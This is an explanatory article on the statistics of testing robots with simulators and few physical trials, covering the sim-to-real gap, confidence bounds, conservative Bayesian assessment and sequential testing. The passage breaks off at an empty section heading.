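# Measuring how well simulation predicts physical failure rates when physical trials are few

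## What does it mean for a simulator to predict reality?

A simulator is a computer program that calculates what a machine would do under given conditions. Engineers use simulators to test robots, vehicles and other controlled machines, because physical trials take time, cost money and sometimes put people at risk. A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight. But it tests a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. The difference between the predicted and actual behavior is called the sim-to-real gap.

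*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) argues that an exact copy of real-world physics is neither achievable nor necessary. Testers therefore need to know which conclusions hold despite the gap between simulation and reality, and how to check them with the few physical trials that most budgets allow.

### A warehouse arm and 60 trials

An imaginary warehouse robot arm uses suction cups to lift packages one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and set each one on a small mobile robot. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a fleet of similar real arms at Amazon that picked over 200 million packages with a 98% success rate. The imaginary arm's owners have a simulator that can run as many picks as they like, but money for only 60 physical trials.

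Sixty trials is a lot by the standards of robotics research. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on learned robot controllers and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals.

A **physical trial** is one run of the real system under defined conditions, with a recorded outcome. Here, it is one attempted pick. The engineers have to settle what counts as a failure before they start, because the same 60 videos can give different failure rates under different rules. Li and colleagues count a failure when the arm finds no workable pick, drops the package, or lifts two packages at once. Arkhangelskiy counts a lost item as a failure but treats a run that hits the time limit as unfinished.

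The **failure probability** is the chance that one run, drawn from the conditions of actual use, ends in failure. (Engineers speak of a failure rate when they count per hour or per mile.) Those conditions have a probability distribution of their own, the **operational distribution**, and the failure probability depends on it as much as on the arm. Suppose 90% of packages are rigid boxes, which the arm fumbles 2% of the time, and 10% are crumpled plastic bags, which it fumbles 30% of the time. The failure probability is then

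0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048, or 4.8%.

An engineer who splits the trials evenly between boxes and bags should expect 16% of them to fail. That rate is accurate for an even split, but it doesn't predict how often the arm will fail on a working day. The choice of picks also affects the failure rate in real data. About 15% of the picks in Amazon's main training set were failures, because the engineers collected extra failures for the software to learn from. In their test sets, the arms failed on about 6% of picks.

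Suppose the arm fails in 3 of its 60 trials. The observed rate is 5%, but the true probability could easily be higher. A **confidence bound** is a limit computed from data by a procedure that is wrong in at most a stated share of repetitions. For 3 failures in 60 trials, the standard exact method gives a 95% upper bound of about 12.4%. The 95% means that if the engineers repeated the 60 trials many times and computed a new bound each time, at most 5% of those bounds would fall below the true failure probability.

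Finally, a **paired trial** is a physical trial matched with a simulation of the same conditions, including the package, its position and the lighting. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran a laboratory version of this example with a robot arm, a pick-and-place task and 60 paired trials. To match the simulation to the lab, they built 3D models of about 120 objects from photographs, calibrated the simulated cameras against the real ones and scanned the room for the background. Even then, a real pick and a simulated pick from nominally the same start could end differently by chance. So for each real starting position, they averaged the outcomes of 20 simulated picks, with starting positions scattered over a square two centimetres wide.

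### Three claims a simulator can support

The least demanding claim is that one system is better than another. Suppose the engineers have two versions of the gripping software and want to install the better one. The simulator gives failure probabilities of 15% for the old version and 9% for the new, while the true probabilities are 8% and 4%. The simulator overestimates both by a factor of about two, but it still ranks the versions correctly because most of its error is common to both and cancels in the comparison. The ranking is correct whenever the simulator's errors for the two versions differ by less than the true probabilities do. Here the errors are 7 and 5 percentage points, which differ by 2, and the true probabilities differ by 4.

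Simulation errors can cancel in a comparison of two systems, but not in an estimate of how often one system succeeds. A manager deciding how many people to employ to pick up dropped packages needs the success rate itself. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies (a policy is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements) across nine combinations of scene and task. Simulation picked the better policy in eight of the nine, but its success rates were wrong by 31 percentage points on average. In the one comparison it got backwards, the simulated success rate was 37.5% for the first policy, close to the real 40%, but 73.75% for the second, whose real rate was 35%.

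Suppose the arm has a catastrophic failure, such as striking a worker who has reached into its workspace, once in a million picks. An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters when the estimated failure rate is 5%, but it is a thousand times larger than a rate of one in a million.

Worse, there is almost no physical data to check the simulator against. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a small real sample will generally contain no failures when failures are rare. A simulator can match that sample by also showing no failures, and so underestimate the failure rate just as the sample does. Sixty trials will almost certainly show no strikes if the arm strikes someone once in a million picks, and will still show none 94% of the time at the appalling rate of once in a thousand.

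A simulator can also be valuable for finding dangerous failures, which is easier than predicting how often they occur. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports such tests using a video-generating model as the simulator. Given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved its gripper into contact with a human hand. The testers rebuilt their scenarios with physical props and saw the predicted unsafe behaviour. This shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in use, since the testers designed the scenes to provoke unsafe behaviour.

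A simulator can rank systems correctly if its errors roughly cancel, but it needs small errors to predict a success rate, and errors that are small compared with the failure rate to predict rare failures. The number of physical trials needed doesn't always rise in the same order. Ranking two nearly equal systems can take more trials than roughly measuring one of them. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. When Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which package to pick, the methods succeeded on 95.02% and 96.20% of about 90,000 picks each. With only 60 picks each, they could have expected about three failures from the first method and a little over two from the second.

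### What more data can fix

When the simulated and physical failure rates disagree, there are several possible culprits. Zhao and colleagues separate them with a short piece of algebra. Write *r* for the true failure probability of the real system and *s* for the true failure probability inside the simulator, meaning the value that endless simulation would reach. Write *r̂* and *ŝ* for the estimates from a finite number of runs. Then

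*ŝ* − *r̂* = (*ŝ* − *s*) + (*s* − *r*) + (*r* − *r̂*).

The term *ŝ* − *s* is simulation sampling error, and *r* − *r̂* is real-world sampling error. Both arise from chance in which trials are sampled. The remaining term, *s* − *r*, is the simulator's bias.

Suppose the arm's real failure probability is 6% and its failure probability in the simulator is 3%, though nobody knows either figure. The engineers see 310 failures in 10,000 simulated picks, or 3.1%, and 5 failures in their 60 physical trials, or 8.3%. The observed difference, simulated minus physical, is −5.2 percentage points. It is the sum of +0.1 from simulation sampling error, −3.0 from bias and −2.3 from real-world sampling error.

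A million more simulated picks would nearly eliminate the 0.1, and more physical trials would shrink the 2.3. Neither would change the true 3.0-point difference between *s* and *r*. More data only makes the estimates of *s* and *r* more precise, and changing the difference itself requires changing the simulator.

The engineers see only the total. With 60 trials, the physical estimate is typically off by about three percentage points in either direction, as much as the bias they are looking for. If the arm had failed twice instead of five times, the physical rate would have been 3.3%, and the simulator would have looked very accurate despite predicting half the true number of failures. Two or fewer failures would occur in about 29% of such sets of 60 trials.

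Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case for self-driving cars. The simulator passes if there is at least 95% confidence that its near-miss rate is within 2 percentage points of the road rate. On the road, 500 scenarios produce 17 near-misses (3.4%). In simulation, 2,000 scenarios produce 45 (2.25%). The confidence is about 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the simulated scenarios raises the confidence to 91%, mostly because the simulated near-miss rate rose to 2.55% once the new runs were added. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, the confidence would have risen only to about 84%, because about six-sevenths of the statistical variance comes from the 500 road scenarios and extra simulation can't reduce that part. The simulator passes only after the engineers improve it.

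Much of a simulator's bias comes from sensing. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators often idealise cameras, leaving out lens flare and the distortion of moving objects, and add simple random noise where real noise depends on light, temperature and surface. Contact is another large source of bias, because real materials deform and friction changes with speed, but simulators use simplified formulas to run faster. For mobile robots and vehicles, the dynamics also depend on loose debris, uneven grip and a battery whose voltage drops under load. Simulated people tend to follow preset paths, unlike real people. Timing also differs, since real motors lag behind their commands, messages arrive late or not at all, and control loops may run at different speeds in simulation and reality. Parts also wear out. Li and colleagues traced a sizeable share of the failures that their prediction software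 missed to hardware faults such as worn suction cups. If a simulator assumes new suction cups on every run, more runs will not reveal those failures.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Researchers have worked mostly on shrinking the gap between simulation and reality, and rather less on how the remaining gap affects test results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) classifies 235 studies selected from 4,195 publications. Of these, 179 (76%) address reducing the gap. The paper groups the main correspondence metrics into four families: sensor and perception data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Sensor and perception metrics appear in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. Only 61 studies report metrics from more than one family, and three report metrics from all four.

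These are counts of peer-reviewed papers from one database, so they reveal little about what companies do privately, and they don't measure how well any method works. But the imbalance matters because a study that measures only images can't show which discrepancies change a verdict. A sharper simulated image may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car brakes at the last moment.

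Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator's verdict can be wrong. If the simulated conditions are easier than reality, the system can pass in simulation and fail physically, a missed failure that creates false confidence. If the conditions are harsher, or wrong in some odd way, the simulator produces false alarms, which are failures that never occur on the real machine. Engineers then try to repair defects that don't exist.

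Overall failure rates can hide both. Suppose the warehouse engineers run all 60 of their physical trials as paired trials and get this:

| | Real arm succeeds | Real arm fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated arm succeeds** | 53 | 3 (missed failures) |
| **Simulated arm fails** | 3 (false alarms) | 1 |

The simulator predicts 4 failures in 60 trials and the real arm has 4 failures in 60, but the simulator misses three of the real failures and predicts three that don't happen. The rates still agree because the bias *s* − *r* equals the probability of a false alarm minus the probability of a missed failure, so the two can be large and cancel. This may be fine for the manager hiring people to pick up packages, but it's close to useless for an engineer using the simulator to find out which packages the arm drops.

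Some disagreement between paired runs is only chance, since a real arm can succeed on one run and fail on another from what looks like the same start. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask for sets of paired runs to be published with the whole table of results, and with routine cases kept apart from those near the pass mark. Missing a failure in which the arm strikes someone is worse than raising a false alarm about one, because the missed failure injures a worker while the false alarm wastes an engineer's afternoon. Testers can set a stricter pass mark in the simulator, for example by failing any run in which the arm comes within ten centimetres of a person. This should catch more of the real dangers but will also raise more false alarms.

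## How many physical trials does it take to bound a failure probability?

Suppose the warehouse arm completes all 60 physical trials without a failure. The arm may be very good, or it may fail on 3% of picks and have been lucky. Engineers bound its failure probability by calculating how likely 60 straight successes would be at different failure rates.

If the arm fails on each pick with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent picks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

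(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 60 trials the solution is about 4.9%. An arm that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 60 without a failure.

If *n* trials produce no failures, the **rule of three** puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability *p* at about 3/*n*. The exact bound solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3. For 60 trials the rule gives 5%, which is close enough to the exact bound of 4.9% for most purposes.

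Engineers planning a test usually start with the bound they want, *p*, and solve for the number of trials, *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. The table shows these numbers, along with the larger number of trials needed for each bound if the arm fails once.

| Failure probability to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
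| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million |

Making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. At 600 picks an hour, 3 million picks would take the arm about seven months without a break. Some aircraft systems have to meet targets a thousand times stricter.

A good arm can easily fail these tests. An arm as reliable as Amazon's, with a 98% success rate, has only a 30% chance of completing 60 picks without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing the 299-trial test for a 1% bound, an arm must fail no more than about once in 2,800 picks, a rate 28 times lower than the bound.

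### When the arm fails during the test

For a test with failures, the same reasoning gives the **Clopper-Pearson bound**, the exact method behind the earlier figure of 12.4% for three failures in 60 trials. If the arm fails *k* times in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. With one failure, the equation is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* *p* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

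The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. Each further failure adds another term. For 60 trials, the bound rises from 4.9% with no failures to 7.7% with one and 10.1% with two. Engineers who also want a lower limit can allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Three failures in 60 trials then give an interval from 1.0% to 13.9%.

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) derive this bound for robots and point out that several popular alternatives, including the Wald and Wilson intervals, don't guarantee their stated error rate. They checked the bound on a simulated walking robot by computing it 1,000 times, each time from 100 new runs, with a permitted error rate of 20%. At least 80% of the bounds held, as the theory requires.

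The guarantee depends on the trials being independent and on engineers choosing the number of trials in advance. If a team plans 299 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 473, the error rate is higher than 5%.

Vehicles run continuously, so engineers count their failures per hour or per mile. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the number in *T* hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3.00/*T*. The numerator rises to 4.74 with one failure, 6.30 with two and 7.75 with three. For a thousand hours without a failure, the upper bound is 0.003 failures per hour.

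The best-known use of this arithmetic comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. (Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial, which gives the same answer as the Poisson formula at such a low rate.)

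### Why comparing two systems costs more

Completing the 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are better takes far more miles. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the cars are only 5% safer, the figure is 215 billion.

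Their formula shows where the miles go. Write λ₀ for the human rate and λ₁ for the cars' rate. The number of miles is

*n* = λ₁ × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (λ₀ − λ₁)²,

where 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80%. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the driving. To put a ceiling on one rate, testers only have to make higher rates implausible, but to separate two similar rates they have to measure very precisely.

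*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. The objection is right about low counts. After one death, the normal approximation puts the upper limit on the expected number at 2.6, when the exact limit is 4.74. After no deaths, it puts the limit at zero, even if the car has driven only one mile. But Kalra and Paddock don't use the approximation for their 275 million figure, and their 5 billion miles would produce about 43 deaths, enough that the approximate limit is only about 3% too low.

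They also treat the human death rate as known exactly. The warehouse engineers don't know their baseline rate exactly when they compare their old gripping software, which fails on 8% of picks, with the new version, which fails on 4%. If they knew the 8% for certain, they would need roughly 230 picks with the new version for an 80% chance of showing that it is better. If they have to measure both rates, they need roughly 430 picks with each version, or 860 in total, because both measurements then have sampling error.

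Choosing among many versions also requires more trials. If the engineers test ten and install the one with the best record, that record is probably partly luck. Vincent and colleagues show that a bound on the chosen version's failure probability needs a correction for the number of candidates. The simplest correction divides the 5% error equally among the ten, which raises the number of failure-free trials needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 528 per version.

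### Using what the assessor already believes

None of these counts depends on what the engineers knew before the first trial. That seems wasteful if, for example, they have installed a simple and thoroughly checked safety circuit.

Assessors have long used such knowledge informally. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Experts couldn't agree that the protection software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that if they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is legitimate. Without test results, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure of the stronger claim, which is rarely realistic,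 but test results make the argument much more useful.

In Bayesian inference, the assessor describes their beliefs about the failure probability as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. Choosing the whole distribution is difficult. A common choice is the uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1. It gives almost the same counts as the zero-failure formula (298 trials instead of 299 for a 1% bound). An assessor who uses it is 99% sure, before any testing, that the arm fails on more than 1% of its picks, so the prior is less neutral than it looks.

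Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the number of trials required can depend heavily on the details of a prior. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free trials justify a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure probability, and assumed the worst about how belief is spread within each range, the same claim required 46,861 failure-free trials, about ten times as many.

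In **conservative Bayesian inference**, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior that they can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the version that applies here. The arm drops far too many packages for a 1% bound on drops, so this example uses a rarer failure, in which the gripper crosses the edge of its permitted workspace. A separate circuit is meant to cut the motors before that happens. After reviewing the circuit, an assessor is 80% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.01%, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1%.

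Infinitely many priors fit the assessor's statement, and each gives a different confidence after *n* failure-free trials. The method finds the one that gives the lowest. A clean record raises confidence by being more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so the least favourable prior makes the two cases as similar as it can:

- The 80% has to lie somewhere between 0 and 0.0001. It sits at 0.0001, where a clean record is least likely.
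- The other 20% could lie anywhere above 0.0001. Anything up to 1% would make the claim true, so the whole 20% lies above 1%. It sits just above, where an arm that breaks the claim is most likely to get through the test.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, prove that the prior giving the lowest confidence puts all its probability on two points. They show that any prior can be replaced by a three-point prior, that removing the middle point lowers confidence, and that moving the remaining two points can then reduce it to its minimum.

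Bayes' theorem then gives the worst-case confidence after *n* failure-free trials:

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ).

The assessor's confidence in the 1% bound passes 95% after *n* = 157 trials without a failure. An arm with a failure probability of 0.0001 has a 98% chance of getting through that many trials without failing, and an arm with a failure probability just above 1% has a 21% chance. If the engineers can run only 60 trials and see no failures, the assessor's confidence rises from 80% to 88%.

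The saving depends heavily on the 80%:

| Prior confidence in 0.0001 | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 517 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 80% | 157 |
| 90% | 76 |
| 95% | 0 |

For cars, the number of miles required also depends on how confident the assessor already is in their safety. Kalra and Paddock require 275 million miles without a death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues require 69 million if the assessor is 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% sure.

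A failure during the test sets this assessor back much further than it would under Clopper-Pearson. If the assessor has said only that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, the least favourable prior can put the 80% at zero. One failure then rules out a probability of zero, and confidence is permanently lost. To avoid this, the assessor has to justify a lower bound on the probability as well as an upper bound. With a lower bound of one in a million, one failure raises the number of trials required from 157 to 1,073.

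The floor also needs care, because its effect can depend on how much detail the failure log records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can raise false alarms or miss dangers. An assessor who has justified a floor only for the total error rate, and who knows which kind of error occurred, loses all confidence after a single error. An assessor with the same beliefs, but a log that records only that an error occurred, can regain confidence through more failure-free operation. The less detailed log seems to support a stronger claim only because it omits the type of error.

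### When no amount of testing helps

Now suppose the assessor has no opinion about 0.0001 and states only 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. The least favourable prior puts 80% of its probability at exactly 1% and the other 20% just above it. A clean record is practically as likely at one value as at the other, so the factors 0.99ⁿ cancel in the formula, and worst-case confidence stays at 80% whether the arm passes 157 trials or a million.

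The number of failure-free trials needed rises steeply as the bound the assessor already believes approaches the bound to be claimed. An assessor who starts out 80% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.5% needs 310 failure-free trials to become 95% sure that it is at most 1%. If the initial 80% belief is in a bound of 0.9% instead, the same claim takes about 1,540 trials.

This may seem absurd, since anyone who watched a million perfect trials would conclude that the arm was very safe. Bishop and colleagues say much the same about a related result, in which an assessor who starts out 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005 can never claim anything better than 0.0005, however long the system runs without failing. They think that real experts would find this too pessimistic, and suggest that the assessor also state a probability that the system has no faults at all.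 Such a belief could be reasonable for a simple safety circuit with a formal proof of its design. If the prior includes even a small probability of no faults, enough failure-free trials can support a claim as strong as the assessor likes.

### What the two kinds of confidence mean

After 299 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 1%. An arm with a failure probability above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 299 trials without failing. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the arm's failure probability is below 1%, though most readers of the report will think it does.

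The difference can be large. Imagine a hundred arm designs, of which ten never fail and ninety fail slightly more than 1% of the time. All ten good designs pass the 299-trial test, and so do four or five of the bad ones. The test passed fewer than 5% of the bad designs, as intended, but almost a third of the designs that passed are bad.

Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim is true, given the test results and the prior. This is what the warehouse's owners want to know, but the answer is only as good as the prior. A frequentist will object that nobody has tested the 80% prior. If the evidence about the safety circuit justified only 50%, worst-case confidence after 157 failure-free trials would be 83% instead of 95%. An assessor who wants to please the manufacturer could also set the prior at 95% and claim that confidence without any trials.

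Bayesians reply that ignoring prior evidence is also a choice, and often a strange one. In a mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who reworked the RAND problem argues that it is unrealistic to judge a self-driving car only by its accident-free miles, because nobody would develop one without taking many precautions. In the example of the hundred designs, a Bayesian would have started with 10% confidence and required more than 500 trials.

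Both objections are sound, and the conservative method answers only part of the frequentist's. It prevents an assessor from adding unstated beliefs about the shape of the prior, but its result still depends on the stated 80%. Salako and Muhammad (2026) recommend repeating the calculation for every value that an assessor could reasonably defend. If those values run from 50% to 90%, the arm needs between 76 and 296 trials, and a cautious owner would run 296. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that some of the prior confidence could come from simulation, in which case errors in the simulator would carry over into the prior.

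## Can testing stop early without spoiling the guarantee?

Extending the 299-trial test to 473 trials after a failure raises the error rate above 5%, because a bad arm gets a second chance to pass. Continuing to 628 trials after a second failure gives it a third chance.

An arm that fails on 1% of its picks has a 5.0% chance of passing at trial 299. It has a further 2.6% chance of failing once by then and reaching trial 473 without a second failure. Its total chance of passing is 7.6% by trial 473, 9.3% by trial 628 and 10.7% by trial 773. Engineers who recompute the Clopper-Pearson bound after every trial, and stop when it drops to 1%, run the same risk, because these are the earliest trials at which the bound can get that low for each number of failures.

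Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measures it in simulated surveys where respondents choose at random between invented political candidates, so there is no effect to find. A standard test with a 5% error rate, repeated after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, found a false effect in about 35% of the surveys. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out that the error rate climbs to 100% if the checking never ends. A test or bound is **anytime-valid** if its error guarantee holds whenever the experimenter chooses to stop. In the survey simulation, the anytime-valid test's error rate stayed below 5%.

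Stopping a test early is always safe once later results can't change the verdict. If a test allows one failure, for example, engineers can stop after the second.

### Wald's test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for factory quality control that lets an inspector decide after every item whether to continue. The **sequential probability ratio test** compares two stated failure probabilities. The engineers choose 1%, which the owners would reject, and 0.1%, which they would be delighted with. They start a score at 1. After each pick they multiply it by the probability of that outcome for a 0.1% arm, divided by its probability for a 1% arm:

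- after a success, 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009
- after a failure, 0.001/0.01, or 0.1

The arm passes if the score reaches 20 and fails if the score drops to 0.1. Otherwise the engineers run another trial.

An arm that never fails reaches the passing score of 20 at trial 332. Each failure divides the score by ten, and the arm needs about 254 more successes to make up for it, so an arm with one failure passes at trial 587. The owners can run only 60 trials, and 60 trials without a failure give a score of just 1.7.

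Wald's formulas set the limits at (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the permitted chance of passing the 1% arm and β is the permitted chance of failing the 0.1% arm. For α = 5% and β = 10%, the limits are 18 and 0.105. These limits are approximate and would pass the 1% arm 5.3% of the time here. The stricter limits of 1/α = 20 and β = 0.1 guarantee that neither error rate exceeds its permitted value.

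### The score as a gambler's money

To see where the guarantee comes from, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the arm's success before every pick, at odds that would be fair if the arm failed 1% of the time. Against a 1% arm, the average bet multiplies the gambler's money by

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

The gambler can expect to get rich only if the arm fails on less than 1% of its picks, because betting against a worse arm loses money on average.

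A **test martingale** is a score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the hypothesis under test is true, stays level on average from each trial to the next. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe it as the wealth of a player in a betting game. **Ville's inequality** limits how often such a player gets lucky. If *M*ₜ is the wealth after *t* trials, then

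P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α for some *t*) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could quit on reaching $20 and average more than $1, which is impossible at fair odds. The inequality also holds when the odds are worse than fair, so it covers every arm with a failure probability of 1% or more.

Because the inequality covers the whole length of the test, the engineers can stop for any reason. Wald's theory is narrower because, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains, it fixes a particular stopping rule in advance to achieve both error rates. According to *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023), Ville's inequality lets experimenters stop, or report their highest score so far and continue, but it doesn't let them change the later experiment or the betting scheme.

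The 299-trial test is also a bet, in which the gambler stakes all the money on every trial. The money grows by a factor of 1/0.99 after each success and passes $20 at trial 299, but a single failure loses all of it. Wald's gambler keeps back a tenth of the money each time, so reaching $20 takes 33 more trials.

No betting strategy can pass an arm in fewer than 299 trials. An arm that fails in 1% of trials has slightly more than a 5% chance of completing 298 without a failure, so any rule that passed arms at that point would exceed the 5% limit on passing bad arms. Sequential testing therefore doesn't reduce the number of trials needed in a zero-failure demonstration.

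### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Manufacturers prove reliability to their customers with **reliability demonstration plans**, which set the number of trials and the number of failures allowed. A plan has two error rates. The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad product passes, and the producer's risk is the chance that a good one fails. A 95% confidence bound controls only the consumer's risk.

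The table compares three fixed plans with Wald's test, using limits of 20 and 0.1. The averages assume that testers stop as soon as the verdict is settled.

| Plan | Consumer's risk (1% arm passes) | Producer's risk (0.1% arm fails) | Average trials, 0.1% arm | Average trials, 1% arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no failures | 5.0% | 26% | 259 | 95 |
| 473 trials, one failure | 5.0% | 8.2% | 459 | 194 |
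| 628 trials, two failures | 5.0% | 2.6% | 624 | 293 |
| Wald's test | 4.8% | 3.7% | 412 | 221 |

The 299-trial plan is short because the manufacturer bears the risk that a good arm will be rejected. The plan rejects a quarter of arms whose failure rate is a tenth of the bound. Reducing this producer's risk below 4% takes 628 trials with a fixed plan, but about a third fewer on average with Wald's test. About 72% of these good arms pass Wald's test at trial 332, but between 1% and 2% need more than a thousand trials.

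Wald's test also rejects very unreliable arms quickly. For an arm that fails on 5% of its picks, the test takes about 39 trials on average. That saves over 430 trials if the engineers would otherwise have run all 473, but almost none if they would have stopped at the second failure.

### Intervals that hold throughout the test

The owners may want an estimate instead of a verdict. A **confidence sequence** is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct one by playing a separate betting game against every possible value of the mean. When the money in a game reaches $20, they discard that value, and the remaining values form the interval.

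This works for any outcome scored between 0 and 1, so the engineers can give half marks for a package that the arm lifts but puts down in the wrong place. In one simple version, the interval after *t* trials is the average score plus or minus

(ln(2/α) + *t*λ²/8) / (*t*λ),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen in advance. With λ = 0.70, which suits a test of about 60 trials, the margin at trial 60 is 0.175. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard fixed-sample method, gives the same margin for a test planned at 60 trials. At trial 30 the sequence's margin is 0.26, against 0.25 for a test planned at 30, and at trial 120 it is 0.13 against 0.12. The freedom to watch costs about 6% in width at half or double the planned length.

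These margins are wide because they allow for the most variable scores possible. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give intervals based on the variance estimated during the test. In large samples, the width of these intervals is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so a standard deviation of 0.2 would make them 40% as wide as in the worst case of 0.5.

In other problems, anytime validity can reduce a test's efficiency much more. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) compares tests by their power, the chance of detecting a real effect. In one example, a fixed-sample test had power of 0.90 and a betting-type test had 0.44. Holmes and Walker's alternative repeatedly calculates how likely the planned final test is to find an effect, given the data so far and assuming that no effect exists. Testing stops when that probability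 is high enough. This method had power of 0.91 with a maximum sample about 2% larger than the fixed test's, but the experimenter has to commit to a maximum.

### Comparing two robot policies

Robotics laboratories usually do limit the number of trials, because someone has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a method for comparing two policies under such a limit when each trial ends in success or failure. The tester chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials per policy. Before testing starts, a computer works out which pairs of success counts would justify stopping at each trial, spreading the permitted error evenly over the test.

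On hardware, STEP saved the most trials when the difference was large. Snyder and colleagues compared an early and a late version of a towel-folding policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials per policy with a maximum of 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500, so allowing for a much longer test would have added only four trials per policy.

The publicly available policies Octo and OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 of 100 trials, respectively. This difference was too small for STEP or any of the rival methods to establish which policy was better. If those were the true success rates, a test would need around 500 trials per policy to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

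The number of runs needed depends heavily on the task. In three simulated tasks, each capped at 500 runs per policy, STEP needed 36 runs per policy to separate success rates of 8% and 39%, 131 to separate 40% and 56%, and 225 to separate 0% and 3%. Across the three tasks, STEP needed 392 runs per policy, compared with 554 for an anytime-valid betting method and 578 for an older sequential method.

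STEP controls the chance of declaring the new policy better when it isn't, which resembles the consumer's risk. It also makes the chance of missing a real improvement as small as it can within the maximum number of trials, but it can't guarantee a particular figure because the improvement may be tiny.

### Giving partial credit

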